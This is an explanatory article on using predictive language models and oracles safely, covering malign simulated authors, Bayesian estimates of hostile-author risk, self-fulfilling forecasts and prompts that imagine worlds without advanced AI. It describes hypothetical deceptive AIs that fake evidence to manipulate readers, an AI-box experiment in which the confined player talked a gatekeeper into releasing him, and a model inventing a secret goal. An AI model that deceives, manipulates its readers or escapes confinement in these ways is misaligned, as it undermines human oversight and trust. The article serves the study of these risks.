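# Counterfactual and pre-AI conditionals as defenses for predictive models and oracles

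## What a predictor is and why the imagined author matters

Counterfactual and pre-AI conditionals are proposals for getting useful work out of a very capable AI system that only predicts text or answers questions. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, learns by guessing how pieces of text continue. People can use this skill by giving the model the opening of a document they want, such as a research report, and letting it write the rest. But predicting a document partly means predicting its author. If the most likely author of an outstanding report is an AI, a good predictor will predict what that AI would write, and that AI may be hostile to its readers. The proposals try to prevent the model from predicting such an author, or to stop the prediction from steering the people who read it.

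Much of the vocabulary comes from *Conditioning Predictive Models*, in which Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) asked how to use a powerful predictive model safely without being able to read off what it internally represents about the world. The rest comes from an older literature on "oracles", AI systems that can only answer questions.

### Predictors and cameras

A predictor is a model that outputs the observations it expects next, given the observations it already has. Hubinger and colleagues take their starting picture from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Paul Christiano and others. A camera films a diamond in a vault, and an AI system predicts the camera's future frames. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the lens. The camera's frames look the same as if the diamond were still there, and so do the predicted frames. The predictor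 may well represent the theft internally, but it outputs only frames, which still show a diamond.

A language model's "camera" is the whole process that turns the world into training data. People write things, some of it ends up on the internet, and a developer scrapes and filters the result and splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words). To predict what comes out of that process, a model has to represent something about both the world and the process. Hubinger and colleagues picture this as a network of hidden states, only some of which influence what the camera records. Even the date of a document is a hidden state, since training text arrives in no particular order and the model has to estimate when someone wrote it.

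Training pushes such a model toward accurate probabilities. The standard training score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. As Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, explain, this score is "strictly proper": if the outcomes really have probabilities q₁, q₂, …, the expected score

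Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

is highest when the reported probabilities pᵢ equal the qᵢ, and nowhere else. The guarantee holds only if the report has no influence on the outcome, a condition that matters a good deal below.

### What a prompt does

When someone prompts a predictor, they make it assume that certain text turned up in front of its camera. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional. The predictor then works backwards to the states of the world that would most plausibly have produced the text, and forwards again to what those states would produce next. In symbols, with h standing for a hidden state (who is writing, when, and for what purpose):

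P(continuation | prompt) = Σₕ P(continuation | h, prompt) · P(h | prompt)

The person writing the prompt controls the prompt but not the second factor, the probability of each hidden state, and most of the trouble starts there. The same observation can lead to different inferences about the hidden state, depending on what information the model has. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of conditioning a model on their first author, Evan Hubinger, moving out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wants to be near his family, while a model with data showing that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there was an earthquake.

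An observation conditional therefore cannot guarantee that a particular fact is true. A prompt can include the words "New York Times", and with the right training data it might include the newspaper's web address, but a forger could have produced either. Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) can also act as an observation conditional, with the same limit.

Chess is a clean test of whether networks infer things about an unseen author. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on 16 million game transcripts, only to predict the next character. The transcripts listed moves, and the training objective did not include the players' skill. Karvonen then fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated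 above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model, against 69.3% on a copy of the network with random weights. The second figure is rather high, so some of the signal does not depend on training the network, but the gap is large.

Karvonen also changed the estimate directly, by pushing the larger model's activations in the "strong player" direction. In normal games, this raised its win rate against the weakest setting of the Stockfish chess engine only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%. In games that began with 20 random moves, it raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that a game with random moves looks like a game between bad players, so the model predicts bad moves. If that is right, the opening moves worked as an observation conditional implying that the game's authors were weak players, which the experimenter had not asked for.

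Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, separate the assumed author from the model's knowledge more sharply. They studied Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves and receives the player's rating as an input. With the board and the network's weights held fixed, it predicts a blunder for a weak player and the best move for a strong one. Yet probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, stayed about 96% accurate at every rating. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the network, its accuracy at finding the best move for the lowest-rated players went from 14.4% to 82.8%. The chess knowledge had been there all along, and the assumed player decided how much of it reached the move. (They picked positions where the prediction flips with the rating, so the result says nothing about how often this happens. And Maia-2 receives the rating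 outright, where an ordinary language model has to guess.)

### The strong game and the full solution

The same thing seems to happen with prose. Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend.) The model continued with a paragraph about how no single solution exists, which is a fair prediction of what a document with that title would contain. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the heading, referring to a research group called the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote the introduction to a report that presents a full solution. These are two samples from a fine-tuned model that is now several generations old, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether the second was the model's best attempt or just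 a prediction of a document that claims success. Still, the obvious practical lesson for anyone who wants good output is to write a prompt that implies a better author.

Asking a predictor for very skilled work can make the implied author a machine instead of a human. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of conditioning a predictor on "an exceptionally strong chess game". In 1990, the most likely explanation for such a game was a pair of exceptional human players. By 2022, if the game was strong enough, a machine had almost certainly played it. The same request can therefore imply a different author when the population of possible authors changes.

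If a good predictor is asked for a full solution to alignment that appears one year from today, instead of the game, it has to weigh two improbable explanations. Human researchers might find a solution within the year, or a deceptive AI system, one that conceals its aims, might already exist and have published something that passes for a solution in order to manipulate whoever asks for it. The more impressive the requested document, the less probable the human explanation becomes relative to the other. A malign simulated author is a hostile AI that the predictor takes to be the source of its text. This can happen even if the training data contains no examples of one, because the predictor only has to give the possibility some probability.

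In one anecdote, a model named a machine author without being asked to. Hubinger and colleagues gave an earlier model, text-davinci-002, the title "The future of AI", and it produced a few bland paragraphs ending with a line that credited "an AI writer". When they put the byline at the top instead, the model filled in "Sophia". They note that fine-tuning may have biased the model toward calling itself an AI, so the example is weak evidence about what the model inferred about the author.

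### Why a weak imitation is still dangerous

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a predictor with only human ability could be dangerous when it imitates a superintelligence, even though it cannot work out what a superintelligence would write. They compare it to a human alignment researcher who does their best to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. Nobody should trust that researcher's papers. The imitator only needs to understand that such an AI could exist and might try to deceive people, which humans plainly can. Hubinger and colleagues think that hundreds of such researchers at work could make the danger existential.

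The first half of this argument is hard to dispute. Text written to mislead is unsafe to rely on, whoever writes it, and readers will check it less carefully if they believe it is an honest human's best work. The second half depends on scale and on how much people act on the output, so the size of the harm will vary with the predictor's ability and its users' vigilance.

More recent models can readily produce a sinister character through ordinary text prediction. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, report a test on Claude Opus 4, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They began the model's reasoning with a phrase about taking care not to reveal its secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as "making paperclips", the stock example in writing about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded that goal, and think it more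 likely that the model drew on its training text to supply a fitting secret for an AI character. However, the prefix largely prompted this result by implying a secret goal, and the model's visible answer was harmless.

Marks and colleagues explain a stranger result in the same way. When developers fine-tune a model to slip security holes into code for users who asked for ordinary code, the model later expresses a wish to harm humans in unrelated conversations. Training on the same code does not have this effect if the prompts openly request insecure code. In their explanation, insecure code is evidence of a malicious author unless the user asked for it, in which case it suggests an obliging one, and the model later behaves like the inferred author.

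### When the prediction changes the world

A prediction can also do damage when no hostile author exists, through its effect on the people who read it. The oracle literature has worried about this from the start. An oracle is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes it as a confined system that has no physical manipulators and communicates with people only by text. Text alone can still be dangerous. The same paper describes role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer, played the confined AI and talked his human gatekeeper into releasing him in three of five attempts. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the worst-case assumption that at least one of the answers available to the oracle leads to its escape, and that the oracle knows which.

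Their oracle is an agent that maximizes a reward. A predictor that answers questions is an oracle too, and it can run into trouble through accuracy alone. A self-fulfilling prediction is one that comes true because people read it and act on it. Oesterheld and colleagues define it as a fixed point. Let f(p) be the actual probability of an event after someone announces the forecast p; the forecast is self-fulfilling when f(p) = p. Their example is a newspaper whose AI forecasts a run on a bank, with readers deciding on the strength of the forecast whether to withdraw their money:

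f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If the predictor announces 30%, the true chance becomes about 25%, so that forecast is wrong. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be exactly right if announced.

Accuracy gives no reason to prefer the harmless forecast. Under the logarithmic score, announcing 10% or 90% earns the same expected score, about −0.33, while 60% earns about −0.67 because the outcome is less certain. A forecaster choosing among these three to maximize its score would therefore be indifferent between a sound bank and a ruined one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) adds that people who ask an oracle about future risks usually want a warning that leads them to prevent what it describes, which is the opposite of a self-fulfilling prediction.

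It is unclear whether a language model would choose predictions for their effects. Its training text existed before its predictions did, so training never rewarded it for considering their influence. Hubinger and colleagues observe that training never penalized it for this either. Its behavior on questions about the future therefore depends on how it happens to generalize.

A remedy for the bank run may not protect against a malign simulated author. A forecast cannot cause a bank run if nobody acts on it. But a predictor asked for a brilliant alignment paper can still attribute the paper to a hostile AI, even if it treats its own output as having no influence, and the paper is just as dangerous once somebody reads it.

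### Three defenses and one assumption

A no-AI conditional describes a world where advanced AI is absent or delayed, for instance because a disaster destroyed the factories that make computer chips, so humans remain the most likely authors. Restricting a predictor to past or present observations keeps its predictions to times when a hostile AI was less likely to exist. The strictest version of this restriction trains the predictor only on text from before a chosen date. A counterfactual oracle is scored only when a random event hides its answer from everyone, which removes the reward for influencing readers.

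Each of these involves some pretense or ignorance, and a capable model may see through it. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge that it is a model, of how developers trained it, and of whether someone is currently prompting, testing or deploying it. A model with this awareness might treat a news report of ruined chip factories as a prompt written in 2026.

All three defenses also assume that the model is a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues state that their plan requires a purely predictive model, and they list other things a language model might turn out to be, including a loose collection of heuristics and a deceptive agent that seeks power. Today's assistants are trained extensively after the prediction stage. Marks and colleagues think this later training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, which the underlying model continues to simulate. But they are unsure how complete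 that account is, and especially whether the model has some agency of its own outside the character. If it does, a prompt about a world without AI changes the story the model has to continue but not the model's own aims.

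## How an improbable request makes a machine author more likely

Suppose the model really is a predictor, and someone asks it for a full solution to the alignment problem dated one year from today. Whether it attributes the document to a hostile AI depends on three probabilities, all of them the predictor's own estimates:

- m, the baseline probability: the chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists, whatever the prompt says
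- s, the chance that such an AI would bring about the observations in the prompt
- h, the chance that those observations would turn up if only humans were at work (the letter stood for a hidden state in the last section)

Bayes' rule then gives

P(hostile AI | prompt) = m·s / (m·s + (1 − m)·h)

and when m is small, the odds of a hostile author against a human one are roughly

m · s / h

In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), james.lucassen and evhub derive this update with s set to 1: a condition that would come about naturally with probability x multiplies the odds of a manipulative AI by 1/x. (The second name is Evan Hubinger's username, so the post is not an independent check on his paper.)

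The numbers below are invented, with m at 1 in 10,000.

| Chance of the observations with only humans at work (h) | Risk of a hostile author if s = 1 | Risk if s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 50% |

The two explanations are equally likely when h equals m·s. When s is near 1, this becomes the rule Hubinger and colleagues give, that the output should be expected to come from the hostile AI if an observation is less probable than the baseline. The risk never falls below about m, even if humans would certainly have produced the requested text.

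Hubinger and colleagues think m could be quite high by the time anyone has a predictor this capable, if only because the predictor will be uncertain about what other AI laboratories are doing. The predictor's estimates can also differ from its user's. If the user considers a political event fairly likely but the predictor, which models politics better, assigns it almost no probability, then a prompt describing that event is much riskier than the user realizes. For predictions about the future, the researchers suggest first finding out what probabilities the predictor assigns to such events.

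A hostile AI could also appear later, during the period the predictor has to fill in. james.lucassen and evhub contrast asking for ten years of simulated history, which might be fine, with asking for a thousand, during which someone would probably build a misaligned AI. So a distant date has much the same effect as a larger m. A near date avoids this but lowers h, since humans are less likely to solve a hard problem in one year than in twenty.

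### Why strange details favor the AI

A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models*, an earlier forum post, worried about prompts describing a world where people had outlawed simulations. The commenter thought the most likely such world might be one where a deceptive AI had already taken over and was staging odd events to get someone to simulate them. Another participant asked why that should be more likely than humans doing something odd themselves.

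The formula shows that the argument depends mostly on s. Suppose a prompt describes five unrelated odd events, each with a one in ten chance of happening naturally. The human explanation requires all five coincidences, so h is 1 in 100,000. The AI explanation requires a hostile AI to exist, which has probability m. If that AI would stage whatever the prompt describes, the five events don't make this explanation any less likely. If the AI would not stage them, s falls along with h, and odd humans are the better explanation.

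### Would a hostile AI match the prompt?

james.lucassen and evhub simply assume that it would. The manipulative AI in their post can anticipate what people will ask for in worlds where it does not exist, and it arranges events to match with probability close to 1. It may seem odd that an AI in an imagined world would go to this trouble. But a predictor copies what the imagined AI would write, so an AI that cares about influencing other worlds has a reason to write for the predictor's readers. And if it already controls its own world, a thousand years of fake alignment research costs it very little.

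Faking a document is also easy, since the AI only has to put text in front of the camera, not make the story true. Hubinger and colleagues grant that many hostile AIs might not care about fooling a predictor's readers, and that a smaller s would lower the limit on safe requests proportionally.

Suppose one hostile AI in ten would care about readers in other worlds, and one in ten of those would guess the request and match it. Then s is 0.01, as in the right-hand column of the table, and users can safely make requests a hundred times less probable than before. Nobody has good grounds for either one-in-ten estimate, however. An AI could easily guess that people will ask for "a full solution to alignment", but it would have more trouble guessing a request that depends on some obscure detail.

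Adam Jermyn, a co-author of the Hubinger paper, tried to exploit this in the comments on the lucassen and evhub post. He argued that if the user lists ten equally good conditions and picks one at random, the AI cannot match the choice with probability above 0.1. There might even be a thousand weather patterns that would each push politics in a useful direction.

Lucassen answered with an example in which four helpful events cannot happen together and each has a natural probability of 1/8. The user picks one at random and prompts with it. The AI guesses the user's choice a quarter of the time, so s/h is (1/4)/(1/8), and the odds of a hostile author double. If the user instead writes a vaguer prompt, saying only that one of the four events happened, that has a natural probability of 1/2 and the AI can satisfy it for certain, so the odds also double. For any number n of such events with probability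 q each, both methods multiply the odds by 1/(nq), so randomizing achieves no more than being vague does.

Jermyn accepted this and concluded that users should pick the least specific condition that works. Lucassen wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on randomization altogether. His example depends on the events being mutually exclusive. If all four could happen together, the AI could stage them all, and the random choice would not lower s.

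### Ruling out mistaken humans makes a hostile AI more likely

The formula compares a hostile AI with human authors, and h covers all of those humans, including ones who are mistaken, joking or writing fiction. If a prompt asks only for a document titled "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", h is fairly high, because people can write such a document without having a solution. The risk of a hostile author is then low, but the document is probably worthless.

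*Conditioning Generative Models* describes a prompt that introduces Alice as the world's best alignment researcher. The predictor might write as a confused Alice who only believes she is good at alignment research, so the prompt adds that she has proved 132 mathematical theorems. If humans have already proved them all, this cannot make her much better than the best humans. The next version therefore credits her with solving 47 open problems, with solutions confirmed by three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers. But according to the post, Alice could still have taken over the world and manipulated both the researchers and the programs.

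In the formula, each confirmation makes h much smaller but barely reduces s. The post suggests asking Alice for some of her proofs and checking them independently. That would expose a confused Alice, but not a hostile one, who can also prove theorems.

Hubinger and colleagues face the same problem when they want to rule out parody. They propose adding news coverage, technical reviews and cryptographically signed endorsements to the prompt. If a real solution would attract all of these anyway, adding them makes the prompt only slightly less probable than a request for a real solution. But that request was already improbable. A prompt with the title alone is more probable because it also fits documents that solve nothing.

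### Asking for less

A prompt that implies an author who can solve alignment does not help if the model cannot solve it. Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking for work at the limit of what the model can do. To find that limit, they would list prompts in order of decreasing probability, measure output quality down the list, and stop when it no longer improves, because any prompt further down adds risk without benefit.

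*Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, a follow-up to the post about Alice, gives examples of modest requests. One is for the contents of the AI Alignment Forum, a research website, five years from now, which requires nothing unusual to happen. Another adds the condition that researchers spent more time on the problems the user considers most important. A third is to find out what researchers five years from now wish they had done instead. Hubinger and colleagues similarly suggest asking how to prompt a predictor safely before asking it to solve alignment, since humans are more likely to make progress on the smaller question. They warn that the predicted researchers might conclude that no safe method exists, in which case the effort spent building the predictor could be wasted.

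If no conceivable human society could produce a piece of work, h is practically zero and the predictor will attribute the work to an AI whatever else the prompt says. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect careful prompting to help only with work that is better than an ordinary human's but no better than the best that humans could ever do. The formula suggests that the practical limit is lower, because the predictor must assign a probability well above m·s to humans actually producing the work.

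They also consider accepting that the author may be hostile and restricting its output to machine-checkable proofs. They expect this to help little, because almost none of the outputs people would want can be formally verified, and the author could still exploit a flaw in the checking or influence a human who reads the output.

### Runs in series and in parallel

*Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* rejects a plan to build research in stages by asking for five years of work, putting the result into the next prompt as something that exists today, and asking for five more. The paper argues that research from the future suddenly appearing today "almost guarantees" that a powerful AI is involved. If each round made the human explanation another hundred times less probable, the risk would be 1% in the first round, 50% in the second and 99% in the third, as in the left-hand risk column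 of the table.

Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that this problem cannot keep getting worse forever, because at some point the predictor will correctly predict that a predictive model like itself wrote the research. They think this is still dangerous, since the predictor may not predict that such a model would be aligned. They also object to training the predictor on its own collected answers, because that would give it direct evidence that an AI wrote the text it has to predict.

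According to the follow-up post, a person can read one answer and use it to decide what to ask next without causing this problem, which comes from presenting the predictor with that answer as an event in the world.

The alternative is to split the work into separate runs, each conditioned on a more likely outcome. Suppose a plan has two independent steps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of success, and m is again 1 in 10,000 with s at 1. Conditioning one run on both successes makes h 1 in 10,000 and the risk 50%. Using two runs, each conditioned on one success, makes the risk about 1% per run, or 2% in total. Splitting lowers the risk because the two improbabilities no longer multiply within one run, and the small risks of separate runs roughly add.

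james.lucassen and evhub compare the two methods over a range of values and find that separate runs work better for unlikely plans and a single run for likelier ones. For a small m and two independent steps, separate runs are better when the two success probabilities add up to less than 1.

Running the predictor many times can raise the risk of getting an answer from a hostile author. If each run has a 1% risk and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one hostile author in 100 runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the runs are fully correlated, the chance stays at 1%. Which case applies depends on whose uncertainty the 1% describes. If the predictor is sure whether hostile AIs exist but the user doesn't know what it has concluded, either all 100 answers have human authors or all 100 have hostile ones. If the predictor itself is unsure, each run is an independent draw.

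james.lucassen and evhub add that a hostile AI would prefer the second situation and could help to bring it about by leaving no trace of itself on the internet. This would keep the predictor unsure without lowering its average estimate.

Hubinger and colleagues also consider asking the model the same question in many similar runs and taking the majority answer. This can outvote an occasional hostile answer, as long as that answer does no damage before the vote. Their example of such damage is a predicted AI that tries to hack the computers the model runs on.

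Parallel runs add breadth, but they don't help with a problem that needs long sequential thought. That takes a longer stretch of predicted time, so the user has to make advanced AI less likely during that period. Nobody knows whether alignment research needs breadth or depth more.

### The charge that it works only where it is not needed

Hubinger and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own proposal: "we're only safe if we were already going to be safe". If hostile AIs are unlikely to exist in the coming decades, predictions of those decades are safe to read, but the world was going to be fine anyway. If hostile AIs are likely, the predictions will probably contain them. Using a predictor this way would therefore not reduce the overall danger.

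They accept this for predictions of the future as it stands, but reply that a prompt can instead describe a future where people are less likely to build advanced AI than they really are. The value of the whole method depends on finding such prompts.

james.lucassen and evhub offer a second way out, which is to use the prompt to select for luck. Suppose a research plan has a probability c of succeeding, and the predictor gives a probability n to there being no hostile AI in the predicted world before the prompt adds any conditions. Carrying out the plan in reality works with probability c. Prompting the predictor with the plan's success, and copying the result, works with probability

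n·c / (n·c + 1 − n)

This is larger than c whenever c is below 2 − 1/n. If n is 0.9999, a plan that would succeed one time in ten gives a usable result about 99.9% of the time, because the prompt excludes the nine in ten cases where the plan fails.

The calculation's favorable result depends on some generous assumptions: that the real world contains no hostile AI yet, that the predictor is accurate, and that a written account of success is enough to reproduce it. james.lucassen and evhub point out that the last assumption often fails, because a user can copy a paper out of a predicted world but not a policy victory or a researcher's unwritten skill.

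The original objection also applies again if the plan takes a long time. When n drops to one half, 2 − 1/n is zero and prompting is never better than acting. A predictor that assigns a probability above 50% to a hostile AI within twenty years is therefore no use for twenty-year plans unless the prompt changes that estimate.

How much risk a user should take also depends on the alternatives. james.lucassen and evhub say a user should never assume anything less probable than the odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds of success by other means. If the chance of a manipulative AI, m, is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of success otherwise is 20% (odds of 1 to 4), the limit is about 1 in 40,000. At that limit, the prediction has an 80% chance of coming from the hostile AI, so it is no better than the alternative. They add that approaching the limit would take extraordinary confidence in one's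 forecasts.

### Whether a model's beliefs are coherent enough

This assumes that a predictor has stable values for m, s and h and combines them correctly. Hubinger and colleagues offer the network of hidden states as a way to think about predictors, and they do not claim to have found one inside a language model. A skeptical commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* said it was science fiction to picture models as oracles that simulate entire worlds, and expected a very capable model to behave more like a forecaster who compares many theories of the world. The commenter argued that if a prompt about a long human research effort merely primes such a model, it is no safer than asking for the textbook outright. The reply was that "simulation" only meant predicting observations as if they came from a simulation, with good knowledge of how people think but none of individual cells.

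That reply deals with the complaint about computing power, but a model can predict ordinary text well without assigning a consistent probability to hostile superintelligence, and training does little to correct this. Suppose a predictor assigns a probability m of 1 in 10,000 to a hypothesis that is false throughout its training data. Its total log score over the entire training set is at most −log(1 − m), or about 0.0001, worse than that of a predictor that rules the hypothesis out. Lowering m to one in a million would barely improve the score, but it would reduce the risk from the 1-in-10,000 request from 50% to about 1%. So m depends mostly on how the model generalizes, and james.lucassen and evhub list whether anyone can safely test for it as an open question.

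The predictor might also infer a human explanation that its user overlooked. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model shown unusually good alignment research from the present might infer that the whole field is further along in the world it is predicting. That would keep h from falling very low and limit the probability the model assigns to a machine author.

*The Case for Predictive Models*, a later look back at the proposal, reports that reactions were mostly positive but that the ideas drew little discussion and largely failed to catch on. One commenter there still considers a predictor imitating a deceptive AI "a huge and important problem".

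The direction of the effect is more credible than any of the percentages. Karvonen's chess experiment suggests that predictors can infer an author from surprising text, but nobody has shown that they give a 1-in-10,000 hypothesis the right weight, and they could give it too much or too little. Stories about scheming AIs are common in training text, and the paperclip test on Claude Opus 4 suggests that a prompt's wording can lead a model to imitate a hostile author even when the prompt asks for nothing improbable.

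## Conditioning on worlds where advanced AI is absent or delayed

To set up a no-AI conditional, the user has to invent evidence of a world without advanced AI, because a prompt can supply only observations. james.lucassen and evhub describe how this might work. The user writes fake press statements, news articles and research papers of the kind the internet would contain in the desired world, then adds a title such as "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030", and the predictor writes the rest.

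The predicted world may differ from the one the user had in mind. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a forum post from July 2022, explains that the model weights the worlds that fit the condition by the probability it assigns them, and some of those worlds may contain an AI.

### Two thousand years without machine learning

Adam Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* contains one of the earliest of these prompts, and the most ambitious. It describes a world where humanity bans research on more capable machine learning in the year 2000, treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances, and spends 2% of world GDP on alignment. These measures last 2,000 years. Inspectors observe violations, but none leads to a system with human-level abilities on a list of tests. In the year 4000, researchers publish an alignment textbook, and others spend a century checking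 it. The predictor is then supposed to write out the textbook.

Such a long period gives humans a real chance of solving the problem, but it also gives small risks time to add up. If a secret project had a 1 in 1,000 chance of building a hostile AI each year, the chance over 2,000 years would be 86%. According to the prompt, no violation got that far, but inspectors may have missed one. A commenter on the post similarly pointed out that a company announcing it has solved alignment might be wrong, or might have been misled by an AI, and Jermyn agreed.

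Another commenter pointed out that the predicted researchers are versions of us, so they will probably want to run their own predictors. The commenter suggested letting them do so for parts of the problem. Jermyn preferred a world with no powerful chips, because people in a world with enough chips to run such predictors would probably not be careful enough to stop someone else from building an unsafe AI.

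One commenter, as the last section described, worried that a hidden AI might be staging such odd worlds. The reasoning was that if a strange future is very unlikely to follow from today's world as we believe it to be, much of its probability comes from other possible pasts, including ones where a hostile AI already exists. The commenter therefore wanted to predict only worlds that are reasonably likely given the present. (A ban in 2000 also contradicts what a recently trained predictor knows about history, which is a separate difficulty.)

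A later proposal from the same year tries to reach a similar world in stages. The prompt first describes a delay in advanced AI, then a society that doesn't want advanced AI, perhaps because of a new religion based on the belief that only human work has dignity. The thousands of years of research begin after that. The delay has to come first because a sudden change in human values could otherwise look like the result of an AI manipulating people. The user would explore such futures gradually, perhaps a month at a time, looking for a path that humans could plausibly have taken by themselves.

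Putting the delay first only helps against AIs that people have yet to build. A hostile AI that already existed could stage both the delay and the religion. One reader also doubted that a model able to predict a thousand-year period would exist before someone built a dangerous AI. The proposer replied that a clever model could take shortcuts, so doubling the predicted period might require less than twice the resources, but was not confident about the timing either.

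### Short horizons

The mildest way to make an AI author less likely is to choose a near date. A prompt for next year's research papers doesn't have to invent a disaster that delayed AI, and the predictor should infer that the world has changed little. But a near date also gives humans less time to do the research.

The best date depends on the request. As an invented example, suppose a hostile AI has a 1% chance of appearing each year and would certainly publish whatever document the user is going to ask for. Suppose also that humans have a 90% chance of writing an ordinary research survey by either date in the table, but that their chance of solving alignment is 1 in 1,000 within one year and 1 in 20 within ten.

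| Requested document | Risk of a hostile author, dated one year ahead | Risk, dated ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research survey | 1% | 11% |
| Full solution to alignment | 91% | 68% |

The short horizon makes the survey fairly safe but the full solution more dangerous. A 68% risk is still far too high. To reduce it, the user has to make AI less likely during those ten years without also stopping the researchers.

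james.lucassen and evhub give a toy forecast that helps here. Advanced AI arrives after 25 years on average and an alignment solution after 35, each with a standard deviation of five years. If the two dates are independent and normally distributed, alignment comes first about 8% of the time. A disaster that delays AI by ten years raises this to 50%, and a delay of twenty years raises it to 92%. But if the disaster delays the researchers by just as much, the figure stays at 8%.

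### Shortages and disasters

Hubinger and colleagues list several events that could cause the delay. An event is suitable if it would slow AI substantially and the predictor doesn't assign it too low a probability, whether or not the user wants it to happen.

The prompt might describe a huge earthquake that destroyed chip factories, and include a manufacturer's statement about lost production and forecasts of a shortage lasting years. The predictor should infer that developers can't get the chips for larger training runs. However, the chips already in data centers would keep working, and developers could keep improving their methods. One earthquake also wouldn't damage factories on other continents. The user could add more disasters, but each one makes the story less probable.

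A broken supply chain is a more believable cause of delay. One 2022 proposal is to condition on the United States banning the export of designs for machine-learning chips, which are mostly designed there and made abroad. This should be a fairly mild condition because the country has a long history of protectionist policies. The predictor should then predict a delay of a few years while companies build new factories in the United States. That may be too short to solve a hard research problem, and the rivalry behind such a ban could also lead governments to spend more on AI.

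Another item on the list is a large rise in the price of computing power. The prompt needs to explain the rise, because prices also go up when AI companies are buying large numbers of chips. If the prompt gives only the prices, the predictor could infer that AI progress has sped up.

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it collapse. To condition on one, the prompt would contain reports of disappointing new models, investors pulling out and laboratories closing. The predictor should then infer that few people are still trying to build advanced AI. Unlike a catastrophe, this would leave the rest of society intact. But the chips and published methods would survive too, so the winter could end quickly. Safety researchers might also lose their funding, since people pay for their work largely because they expect powerful AI. And a hostile AI hiding its abilities could produce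 the same disappointing results, so these reports are poor evidence against one.

To condition on a catastrophic solar flare, the user would write warnings from observatories, followed by reports of failed power grids and satellites. The predictor should infer that people have neither the electricity nor the industry for large AI projects. No AI can cause a solar flare, although it could fake the reports of one. A bigger problem is that if the flare took down the internet for years, it is hard to explain how the requested document got into the training data, so the predictor might treat the prompt as fiction. Hubinger and colleagues list as an open question how a model's output changes when someone tells it that the internet has been destroyed or its data collection corrupted.

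Hubinger and colleagues' most extreme example is an all-out nuclear war that sets civilization back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to work for a long time without anyone building an AI. The prompt could contain reports of the war, followed by decades of papers from a surviving institute. They say nuclear war is "not that unlikely", but the scenario also requires the researchers to survive and keep working on alignment in a ruined society. If the predictor assigns the war a probability of 1 in 100, and the rest a probability of 1 in 10 given the war, the full scenario has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The survivors would also have to work mostly on theory, because they couldn't train large models to test their ideas.

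The devastation alone is not a reason to reject such a prompt. james.lucassen and evhub note that a predicted plan only has to get a solution written down. A plan that ruins any chance of using the solution could therefore be excellent in a prediction, though it would be terrible in reality.

### What an improbable catastrophe costs

A catastrophe in the prompt makes it less likely that someone builds an AI later, but more likely that a hostile AI already exists and is staging the reports. Suppose that an ordinary prompt carries a 30% chance of a future AI author, and a catastrophe cuts this to 1%. Treat any such author as hostile. The baseline probability m is again 1 in 10,000, with s at 1. The last section's formula, with the catastrophe's probability c in place of h, gives the chance e that a hostile AI already exists, and then

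total risk = e + (1 − e) · 1%

| Predictor's probability for the catastrophe (c) | Chance that a hostile AI already exists (e) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe in the prompt | 0.01% | 30% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 91% |

With these numbers, conditioning on a catastrophe is safer than using the ordinary prompt only if the catastrophe's probability is above roughly 1 in 4,000. Even a catastrophe severe enough to cut the chance of a future AI to zero would leave a total risk of 91% if its probability were 1 in 100,000.

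The table also leaves out the improbability of the requested document. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and its survivors have only a 1 in 10 chance of writing the document, the joint probability is 1 in 10,000, and e rises from 9% to 50%. So a user who conditions on a very unlikely disaster has to request less impressive work to keep e low.

Being vague about the date can help. A disaster with a 1% chance each year has only about a 1 in 1,200 chance of happening next month, but about a 5% chance of happening within five years. With a vague date, though, someone might build the AI before the disaster happens.

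If s were 0.01 instead of 1, even the 1 in 100,000 catastrophe would leave a total risk of only about 10%.

### Whose probability counts

The value of c in the table has to be the predictor's own estimate, which may differ from the user's. Suppose the user puts the chance of a major nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 and so expects a risk of 10%. If the model's estimate is 1 in 100,000, the risk is actually 91%, even if the user's estimate is more accurate.

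The user therefore needs to elicit the model's estimate before relying on the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be much harder for an alternative present than for the future, since the model may already have information that the event did not happen.

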